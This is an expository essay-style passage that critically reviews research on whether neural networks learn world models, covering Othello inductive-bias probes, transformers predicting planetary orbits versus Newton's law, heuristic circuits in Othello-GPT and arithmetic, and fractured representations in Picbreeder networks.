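The choice of Othello inputs may explain why an untrained transformer scores so well. In ordinary transcripts, two histories almost always lead to the same board if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a learner could seem to know the board by noticing the reordering. Vafa and colleagues therefore picked a board that many ten-move openings reach and used only legal reorderings of the moves that lead to it. The test inputs are the first one to ten moves of each of the 210 resulting openings, or 2,100 inputs in all.

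This precaution works for the complete openings, which all contain the same moves, but much less well for the shorter inputs. Discs never leave an Othello board, so two histories can lead to the same board only if the players have filled the same squares. A learner that used the filled squares and ignored the colors could therefore get a perfect R-IB. It would confuse two different boards only if they had the same squares filled. That requires the same number of moves, which only about a tenth of the pairs have, so its D-IB would be about 0.9 or higher. An untrained transformer can probably get part of the way to these scores, since even random weights pass on some information about earlier moves.

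The same calculation makes it unlikely that the pretrained transformer's low D-IB comes from a failure to represent the board. Most pairs of different boards in this test have different numbers of discs, and a network that finds legal moves 99.9 percent of the time almost certainly encodes differences that large. It seems more likely that fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels spreads each label across many boards even though the network encodes their differences. Some boards may also have no label among the 100 examples. If the network gives all of those boards the same default answer, its D-IB falls even if it represents each one correctly.

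R-IB provides better evidence that the networks don't reuse the board. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of labeled examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853, but its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. With 500 examples, the transformer gave two histories with the same board the same label only 79 percent of the time. Part of the higher agreement with 10 examples probably came from giving nearly every input the same label. Still, a network that learned its answers from the board would treat these histories alike however many examples it saw. R-IB fell for the other four networks too.

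### Three new questions about the board

Random labels are an odd thing to learn, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three more natural tasks. After every move of a game, the network had to answer whether there were more black or white discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, or whether Black was ahead on the edge squares. The table gives the accuracy of the untrained network, then that of the pretrained one:

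| Network | Majority color | Top or bottom half | Edge squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 75.5%, 79.2% | 80.6%, 85.6% | 81.6%, 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6%, 90.1% | 86.4%, 92.7% | 95.3%, 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4%, 95.6% | 85.5%, 96.5% | 96.7%, 99.6% |
| Mamba | 81.6%, 93.7% | 88.8%, 93.1% | 95.2%, 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1%, 97.0% | 89.1%, 97.6% | 96.9%, 99.5% |

Every pretrained network did better than its untrained counterpart on every task. Pretraining cut the transformer's error rate on the majority task from 24.6 to 4.4 percent, though it had not helped the transformer in the test with random labels. The majority color depends on every capture so far, so the network must have carried over something useful about the colors of the discs, though not necessarily the complete board state.

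Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better to these tasks, but their published tables show the opposite. The reported pattern would link poor use of the state to failure on new tasks, as the third premise requires. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report its correlation with performance on each task, ranging from 0.46 to 0.97, without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating the correlations from the tables gives about the same strengths, but the networks with higher ratios transferred worse.

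Much of this is due to one network, the untrained RNN, which labels Othello boards almost at random and so gets a D-IB of 0.990 and a ratio of 22.8. No other network's ratio is above 5. The sum of the two scores avoids this problem, but its correlation with accuracy is close to zero on two of the tasks and only about 0.3 on the third. Ten networks are too few to rule out a link, but these figures don't support the one that Vafa and colleagues report.

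### Boards with the same legal moves

These networks may not group histories by their state. Vafa and colleagues suggest that they instead use the next-token partition, which groups states by their legal next moves. This is plausible because next-token training rewards a network for knowing which moves are legal, and many different boards have the same legal moves.

Two rows of five Othello squares, seen by the player about to move, show how this can happen:

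- mine, mine, yours, empty, empty
- yours, mine, yours, empty, empty

In both rows, the player's only legal move is to the fourth square, which traps the disc on the third. The rows differ in their first disc, which doesn't affect this move but does affect the next one. Once the player has moved, the opponent can trap three discs by taking the fifth square in the second row, but not in the first.

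To look for such mistakes, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to predict the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but their predicted boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This fits the idea, but many single mistakes, like the one in the two rows, would leave the legal moves unchanged by chance. A comparison with boards that contain the same number of random mistakes would show how much of the match is due to chance.

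They also split D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. A network that groups states by legal moves should be worse at telling apart the states within a group, and so score lower on the first kind of pair. All five networks scored lower on those pairs in both worlds. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves.

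A network could also show this kind of gap just because it confuses neighboring positions. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves, but they are also close together, 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways.

The next-token partition also explains very little of the poor Othello scores. The transformer's D-IB is 0.624 for all pairs of different boards and 0.625 for only those pairs with different legal moves. The other networks' scores hardly change either, so they confuse boards with different legal moves too. The partition explains more on the line, where Mamba's D-IB rises from 0.866 to 0.933, halving its shortfall from 1, although the transformer's rises only from 0.677 to 0.710.

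A model can group states by their legal moves and still distinguish the states within a group, as the Manhattan taxi model trained on random walks does. Beckmann and colleagues think this grouping makes the taxi model more robust. But if fine-tuning attached a label to one intersection, the label could easily spread to others with the same legal turns.

### Whether the test is fair to the model

Fine-tuning changes the network that the experimenters want to examine. If it overwrites part of what the network has learned, a low score could come from the test itself. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this worry in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". Vafa and colleagues partly answer it by defining a foundation model, their term for a broadly pretrained model, as a learning algorithm, so any damage from fine-tuning is part of how it learns. That is reasonable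 for people who want to adapt a model to new tasks, but it makes the scores a poor guide to what the network represented before fine-tuning.

In their results for different lengths of fine-tuning, R-IB fell for all five networks between 10 and 500 training steps, and the sum of the two scores fell for four. The LSTM's sum dropped from 1.32 to 1.17, but the transformer's dropped only from 1.36 to 1.34. Overwriting may explain some of the low scores, but for it to explain the transformer's, nearly all of it would have to happen in the first ten steps.

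Because the labels are random, D-IB also penalizes a network for generalizing between similar boards. In most real tasks, similar boards have similar answers, so a network that stores the board square by square, as probes suggest Othello-GPT does, could sensibly predict the same label for two boards that differ by a single disc. R-IB doesn't have this problem, because two histories that lead to the same board should get the same label however the experimenters assign the labels.

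Someone could also argue that a network is right to ignore differences its training task never needed. In the comments on *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, an Alignment Forum post, one reader took this further, claiming that systems trained to win must all converge on the same optimal play and ignore any part of the board that doesn't affect the reward. Another reader doubted that real training gets that far, and added that the same optimal play can come from different internal mechanisms, some with a world model and some with heuristics.

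For a network trained to predict legal moves, the argument holds for the next move but not for the rest of the game. The first disc in the two rows above doesn't affect which moves are legal now, but it determines what is legal one move later. A network that discarded it for good would later make mistakes. A transformer can avoid these mistakes by looking back at the transcript, but training then does little to make it build the compact record of the state that would help it learn a new task.

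*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that denying that a model has a robust world model requires either evidence from the model's internals or an argument that the behavioral test brings out everything the model can do. The inductive bias probe doesn't meet this standard for Othello, where the same pretrained transformer looks no better than an untrained one on random labels but far better on the majority task. The probe can still show that a model failed to reuse the state under one kind of training.

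A more direct way to test the third premise is to improve how well a network tracks the state and see whether it then does better on other tasks. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next token, which pushes it to keep a compact record of the state. They report gains over ordinary next-token training in reasoning, planning and language modeling. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) applies the idea to Rubik's cubes. In one version, a network first learns to predict the color of every square from a sequence of moves, then learns to predict the best moves during fine-tuning. In another, it learns both at once from the same data. A later round of training rewards attempts that solve the cube, and the paper concludes that networks with better world models can perform better after this round.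 Such experiments are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across ten networks, although the extra training signal could also help for reasons unrelated to the state.

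## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it does almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on the same planets, it did badly, and the formulas that best fit its answers look nothing like Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that much of the trouble comes from how the experimenters fed positions to the network and how many past positions they gave it.

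### Ellipses and forces

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse, its place on it and its timing can predict where the planet will be next year. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a law for the force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also covers tides, cannonballs and satellites, which Kepler's description does not.

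For a single planet, the two accounts predict the same positions, so a network's accuracy on positions can't show which one it has learned. Testing the network on forces might show this, because a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to predict them.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity can be calculated from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. A network that relies on ellipses could therefore track the state of a lone planet very well. But it would lack the general rule for how forces change that state, which matters for predicting anything other than a lone planet.

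### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to 10 planets around a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. Each training sequence lists positions at regular intervals, one week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate's range, −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token.

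The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained for 25 passes over the 20 billion training tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² above 0.9999). Compared with a baseline that assumes the planet stays put, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

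Vafa and colleagues then ran the numerical version of their inductive bias test, with weighted sums of the planet's state variables as labels. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Unlike the Othello version, this test's results depend on how a network encodes the state. A weighted sum of positions and velocities is a complicated function of an ellipse's size and orientation, so a network that stored the state as an ellipse could score poorly even if it had kept all the information.

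### Fine-tuning on forces

The force experiments are easier to interpret. In one, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system and gave it the direction and size of the true force for 1 percent of the observations. They rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest had size 1. The force always points at the Sun, so the network only had to reverse the direction from the Sun to the planet and get the relative size right, but its predictions were poor.

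To check that the task was feasible, the researchers gave the same labels to an oracle with access to the true state. The oracle bases its prediction for each new point on the two labeled points with the most similar states. It predicted the forces well.

The other experiment asked only for the size of the force, without rescaling. The network learned from 9,000 systems of one star and one planet, plus two labeled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression to look for a law in its predictions. Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Here the program built candidates out of m₁, m₂ and r with addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, and weighed how well each one fit against how long it was. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies:

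| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's predictions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions recovered m₁m₂/r² all five times.

Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, all five samples are random draws of 1,000 points from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one test set. There is no reason for random draws from the same predictions to follow different laws. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions, so the search returns a different bad one each time. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. If m₁ is the planet's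 mass in units of the Sun's mass, the second formula is practically a constant, since no planet in the simulation has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

The experiment shows that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, because the search easily found that law in predictions that did follow it. But the experiment gives no good evidence that the network contains several laws of its own.

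### What an orbit reveals about mass

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet is harder to move in the same proportion. Planets in the simulation differ in mass by a factor of up to 10,000, so two of them could follow the same path, and be indistinguishable by position, even though the force on one is 10,000 times the force on the other.

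The two labeled moments from each test system make up for this in principle, since the product of the masses is constant within a system. But the network has to infer that product from two labels while it learns from thousands of other systems, whereas the oracle receives the masses as part of the state. Vafa and colleagues also tested only on the moments whose states were most similar to those in the training set, where a method that looks up similar states works best.

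So nobody could have predicted the size of the force from positions alone. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which tests language models on invented universes, argues that a failure to find a law means little if the data could not distinguish that law from its rivals. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark where language models try to discover the laws of simulated worlds. In two worlds where rival laws predict the same observations, models predicted trajectories accurately in 15 cases, and their explanations failed grading in all 15. In worlds where an experiment could separate the laws, the explanations failed in 5 of 9 such cases.

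This objection doesn't apply to two of the orbit experiments. In one, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in our solar system, which removed the masses from the problem, and the network still did badly. In the other, they trained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, with positions measured from each pair's center of mass. The lighter body in a pair makes the wider orbit, so the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the two paths. The formula from that network was F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is wrong, though its force does rise with one of the masses and fall with distance. The failure therefore seems real, but the five strange formulas make it look worse than the evidence warrants.

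### The same question for large language models

Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun at the origin, gave the size of the force for 10 of them, and asked for the rest. They labeled the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention forces in the prompt.

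A physics student who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could have solved this with one of the ten values. That value fixes the constant in k/r², and the coordinates give r everywhere else, so the planet's unknown mass is no obstacle. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave Vafa and colleagues these formulas:

| Model | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | F ∝ m₁ |
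| Claude Sonnet 4 | F ∝ 1 / (m₂ − 0.50) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | F ∝ m₁ |

The formulas add very little evidence that the models didn't apply the inverse-square law here. They come from only five solar systems, and so five pairs of masses, and the forces differ much more between systems than within most of them. A formula that assigned each system roughly the right average would fit well without containing the distance r, even if the predictions within each system were decent. The poor predictions themselves are better evidence. It is unclear whether the models failed to recognize a gravity problem or recognized it and did the arithmetic badly. Reading their written reasoning might have settled this.

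### Seven thousand unrelated bins

Liu and colleagues first point out that before training, every token has a random embedding, the list of numbers that represents it as input to the network. The embeddings of two neighboring bins are therefore no more related than those of two bins on opposite sides of the solar system. To compute r, the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

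To see how much the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned, they looked for the directions in its embeddings that best matched the true x and y coordinates. The fit had an R² of about 0.86 for each. Even with an R² this high, the typical error was about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn, because the bins spread evenly over 100 AU. In the embeddings, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clumps, roughly one for each quarter of the circle.

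This probably understates how well the network represents space. It could hardly predict orbits with an R² above 0.9999 if it represented position no more accurately than that. Embeddings are only its first step, and later layers may work out the geometry in a form that a weighted sum of the embeddings misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly. The bins clearly made a simple map harder to learn, but 0.86 doesn't measure how well the whole network represents distance.

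They also studied how such a map forms, using a simpler problem in which small transformers predict the next point on a sine wave. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

Cutting the bins from 1,024 to 128 divides V by 8 and the error by about 16 (8^1.33). With 102,400 training tokens, for example, the formula gives an R² of 0.991 for 1,024 bins and 0.9994 for 128. Getting the same improvement with 1,024 bins would take about 11 times as much data. Longer embeddings helped only up to about eight numbers per token.

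The formula fits the small experiments very well but doesn't explain the original result. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues found in larger runs that progress slows markedly as data grows, so the formula holds only within the range where they fitted it. The advice to use fewer bins may still be sound, although very wide bins make predictions less precise.

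Bins also hide the force more directly. Gravity bends a planet's path, which changes its displacement from one step to the next. For Earth at weekly steps, this change is about 0.0145 AU, and a bin is 0.0143 AU wide. Rounding three successive positions to the centers of their bins can distort the change by up to two bin widths, which is more than the change itself. The change is even smaller for planets farther out. A network given only binned positions is therefore likely to predict better from a long stretch of the orbit than from a force calculated from the latest few points.

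### Continuous coordinates and noise

A network can avoid the bins by taking in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and predicting the next position as a pair of numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because the network has to use its own predictions as input to generate a long orbit, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this buildup because each prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions.

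Their remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

L = Σᵢ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²,

where f is the network, r is a position, each ε is random and σ sets the strength of the noise. The network learns to predict well from slightly wrong histories, which is what it will face when it relies on its own output. A moderate strength of 0.1 worked best.

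To compare the two approaches, they built a dataset in which a single planet circles a fixed sun, with 100 positions per orbit. When they tuned the number of bins for the binned coordinates and the noise for the continuous ones, continuous coordinates performed better at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could perform worse than bins with a lot of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had seen.

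### Two positions or a hundred

Better input didn't lead to Newton's law by itself. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations to read two sets of quantities. One set consisted of the size of the force and its x and y components. The other described the ellipse: half its length, half its width, and a vector that points along its long axis and shows how elongated it is. The result depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network could see:

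| Quantity read by the probe | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

One pattern gradually gave way to the other at intermediate context lengths. Liu and colleagues call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context network Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have picked it, even though it lacked the precise force representation.

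They chose a context of two because Newton's equation of motion needs only two recent positions. For a small time step Δt and a star of mass M,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long history, so it almost has to compute something like the last term.

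This makes the 0.999 less surprising. Rearranging the equation gives the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force, as approximately

(r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)) / (Δt)².

The x and y components of the force are roughly weighted sums of the coordinates of the position the network is about to predict and the two it has just read. If its activations contain all three positions, a linear probe can roughly recover these components whether or not the network uses a force to make its prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had such cases in mind when they asked that a world model not be readable from the output by an equally simple function. The probes also read the size of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of this kind, so the shortcut can't explain the whole result. Experimenters could test whether the network uses the encoded force by editing it and checking whether the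 predicted path bends as it should. Liu and colleagues report only what the probes could read.

### How far the repair reaches

The reply undermines one reading of the original experiment, that transformers are inherently unable to represent gravitational force. The same kind of network encodes forces or ellipses depending on its context length, and the choice between bins and continuous coordinates affects how well it can represent space. *From Kepler to Newton* also claims that the law is "impossible to learn" without such built-in assumptions, but a handful of failed configurations can't establish that.

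The repair also depends on already knowing the law. Liu and colleagues took their limit of exactly two positions from Newton's equation. They say their assumptions contain little knowledge of the law, which is fair for the very general idea that recent positions matter most, but the two-position limit is much more specific. They concede that probing has a similar limitation, because the experimenter must know which quantity to look for. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier success of this type, in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from a network in 2023 after building Newton's laws of motion into its design. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would not have this prior knowledge.

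The two-position limit works only because the new dataset is simple. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 for every orbit, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and their probes can't show whether a network has learned the role of mass. In the original simulation, stars differ in mass by a factor of ten. A network could work out from two positions where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls, so it would need at least a third position to predict the next step. If a sequence included several planets, the network would also have to look further back to find the same planet's earlier positions.

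Most importantly for the dispute about brittleness, the two studies measured different things. Vafa and colleagues found that the original network failed when it had to learn a new task from a few examples. Liu and colleagues found that their new networks encode forces while doing the task they were trained on, but nobody has fine-tuned these networks to predict forces or anything else. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's mechanism would cope with situations far outside its training data, while one that fits curves would not. Adding a second massive planet, or changing the sun's mass halfway through an orbit, would test this.

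## Many local rules in place of one general mechanism

Little evidence supported the idea that the orbit model used a different law of force for each sample, but the idea fits a common explanation of brittleness. On this explanation, networks solve a task with many separate heuristics where one shared mechanism would generalize better. The heuristics cover only familiar problems, so the network does well on those and fails on others.

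Schoolchildren learn one short procedure for adding numbers of any length, column by column. A network could instead learn many separate rules, such as that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 makes about 90, or that two odd numbers have an even sum. With enough rules, it might get every sum below 1,000 right, and its answers alone would not show which method it used.

Researchers can test whether a model adds with one general mechanism or many local rules by disabling parts of the network. Damaging a general mechanism should affect all sums, while disabling one local rule should mainly affect the sums it covers. New learning provides another test, since an improvement to a shared mechanism should carry over to every problem that uses it. Finding components that respond only to narrow conditions isn't enough to show that a model uses separate rules. A computer's addition circuit follows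 a general algorithm, even though each of its parts only does a simple operation on a few bits.

### Rules in Othello-GPT

Probes and edits had shown that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves, but not how it works out the board from a list of moves. In 2024, student researchers in a training program run by Neel Nanda tried to find out. As Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, they concluded that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large number of independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. One of the rules is:

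If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

Here "yours" refers to the player who has just moved. The four squares are next to one another in a row, so a disc on A4 often traps discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, and B4, C4 and D4 then all belong to that player. But the rule doesn't check the colors of the discs. The move to A4 may have trapped discs in another direction and left a disc of the other color on B4 or C4. When that happens, the network gets the board wrong at first, and later layers correct it.

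The students also looked for neurons that detect when a move is legal. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In three of the later layers, neurons that each favor a single move detected 75.2 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

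When the students switched off one of the pattern neurons in the middle layers, the probability of its move fell by only 1.5 percent on average. They did not measure how much of the network's play the rules explain together, and they could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. Their interim report was not peer reviewed. It provides good evidence that Othello-GPT contains local rules, but much weaker evidence that it contains nothing else.

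### Arithmetic in larger models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for similar rules in four general-purpose language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

To find the parts that matter, they ran a model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the activations of one component into its run on the first. If the component matters, the model's answer should shift from 158 toward 38. The components with large effects form what researchers call a circuit. To check how much of the model's behavior the circuit accounts for, Nikankin and colleagues replaced all other activations with their averages and calculated

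faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(whole model) − S(nothing)),

where S is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The result for Llama3-8B was 0.96 on average.

In this circuit, a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough for the circuit to closely match the full model's behavior. One of these neurons is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

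A neuron like this can't determine the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose other neurons boost numbers ending in 8. Then only 158, 168 and 178 are boosted by both groups of neurons, and a rule with a narrower range could single out one of them.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by the types of rule they followed, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is in a certain range". They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator followed at least one rule.

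The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95 percent, fell by an average of 29 points on prompts covered by that type's rule and by less on other prompts, as expected if the rules are separate. In another test, they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of other important neurons reduced it far less.

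The rules clearly matter, but the 0.96 figure describes the whole circuit, not the rules the researchers named. They also chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, which makes it easier to find rules that people recognize.

The prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the prompts it got right. This doesn't fit very well with the simple account of brittleness, in which errors occur where no rule applies. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on the prompts it got wrong, so the errors seem to depend on how well the rules work rather than how many there are. This comparison used only 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts, all with numbers that the model could handle as single tokens.

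Those tokens also limit what the study shows about other language models. The models read a number such as 226 as one symbol, so they couldn't easily use a procedure that works digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with a token for each digit might work differently. Training a network to predict tokens also does not always produce a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues cite small transformers that learned a proper mathematical algorithm for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

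Finding a different circuit for each kind of problem would not necessarily mean that the model uses a different mechanism for each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the circuits researchers recover may not uniquely identify the mechanism behind them, and cites growing evidence that models reuse components across tasks. In the arithmetic study, about 45 percent of the neurons important for each operator were unique to it, so more than half also served another operator.

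### Whether rules can add up to a world model

Mitchell compares Othello-GPT to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who predicted the positions of the planets with a complicated system of circles moving on circles. The predictions were mostly accurate, but the system wasn't abstract or easy to use for new questions. She doubts that Othello-GPT's rules could easily adapt to a board with ten rows and ten columns. But the network has no tokens for the 36 extra squares, so it would need retraining no matter how it tracks the ordinary board, which makes the test unfair. A better test would change one rule on the usual board and measure how much retraining the network needs.

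If a world model is defined by its states, rules and mapping, the network can compute the mapping in any way, including with heuristics. A large set of crude heuristics would qualify if together they produced the right board for every transcript. Mitchell's definition is stricter because it requires the model to be compressed and efficient, so this dispute is partly about what "world model" means.

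The remaining dispute is whether heuristics cause brittleness, and the Othello results are a problem for that explanation. The Othello model trained on random games is the best-known example of a bag of heuristics, but it passed nearly all of the compression, distinction and detour tests of Vafa and colleagues. Local rules therefore don't have to make a network brittle, at least on a board with 64 squares and 20 million games to learn from. Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics can be enough for legal moves in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to generalize to all possible results in arithmetic.

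A transformer might compute the board this way because it has few layers. Each flip depends on the earlier ones, so a straightforward program needs up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed about past moves, so the model can't look up the finished board from the previous turn and update it. Making a good guess about many squares at once and correcting it later may be close to the best method available.

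Many small rules could form a single algorithm that runs in parallel. If squares all over the board have rules of the same form as the one for A4, one short description could generate them all. The students conjecture that Othello-GPT doesn't follow an algorithm with a short description, but a list of individual rules can't settle whether they are right.

Mitchell suggests that people may rely less on such rules because their limited memory, speed and energy force them to form abstract models. A large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules, so it has less need to compress them.

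### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, broaden the idea of a bag of heuristics into a hypothesis about how networks represent what they learn. They dispute what they call representational optimism, the belief that a network's internal representations improve along with its performance.

A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. A network that counted bricks and apples with separate mechanisms would have a fractured concept of counting. If the kind of object also changed the total, the concept would be entangled too. A unified representation uses one mechanism wherever the concept applies, and a factored one keeps independent things separate. Kumar and colleagues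 hypothesize that ordinary training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. They regard a fully unified and factored representation as an ideal that networks may only approach.

### The two skulls

Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took in a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and output its color. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then made new networks by changing and combining the networks behind the chosen pictures. Over many rounds, without a fixed goal, users arrived at recognizable images such as a butterfly, an apple and a skull.

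Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a layered form that makes exactly the same calculations. They then gave a second network the same layout and random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, its skull looked identical to the original.

The networks differ greatly inside. Each neuron's activity across all pixels forms a picture, so the researchers could look at every step of the computation. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns that becomes symmetrical only at the output.

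To see how each network could change, the researchers varied one weight at a time, replacing wᵢ with wᵢ + t in the picture f(x, y; w₁, …, wₙ) and redrawing it for different values of t. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing one weight opened the mouth while the rest stayed recognizable as a skull, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. Likewise, changing one weight in the Picbreeder apple network swung the stem around the top of the apple, while in the trained version, weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

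A meaningful feature doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron, so the trained network might have been just as orderly when viewed along other directions. Kumar and colleagues checked this by recombining the neurons' activity into its main directions of variation, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. When they changed groups of weights in random directions, the Picbreeder picture still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's picture still lost its structure.

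### Three predicted costs

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture and entanglement to harm generalization, creativity and learning. They expect generalization to suffer where training examples are rare, because a fractured network has a principle only for the cases in which it learned it. A network with a unified version of the principle could apply it to the rare cases too. They think this will matter most at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little text to learn from.

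Creativity should suffer because a good new variation usually keeps most of the old regularities. A butterfly with one small wing would probably still have the same pattern on both wings, and a network that draws each wing separately can't easily produce that. Learning should also suffer, because training moves through the space of possible weights in small steps. If a network does arithmetic separately for calculus and physics, a better method it learns in calculus won't help with physics.

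The skulls bear most directly on creativity. They can't test generalization, because the training covered the whole picture and left no unfamiliar part.

Two of the original researchers have since tested the cost to learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, start with networks that compute the V-shaped function y = |x|. A unified network can compute it as

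f(x) = k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)),

with k = 1. They fine-tune each network on positive values of x only, first toward a steeper or flatter V and then back to the original, and repeat this many times. At the end, they measure how far the untouched negative half has drifted. In the unified network, both halves depend on k, so they can change and return together.

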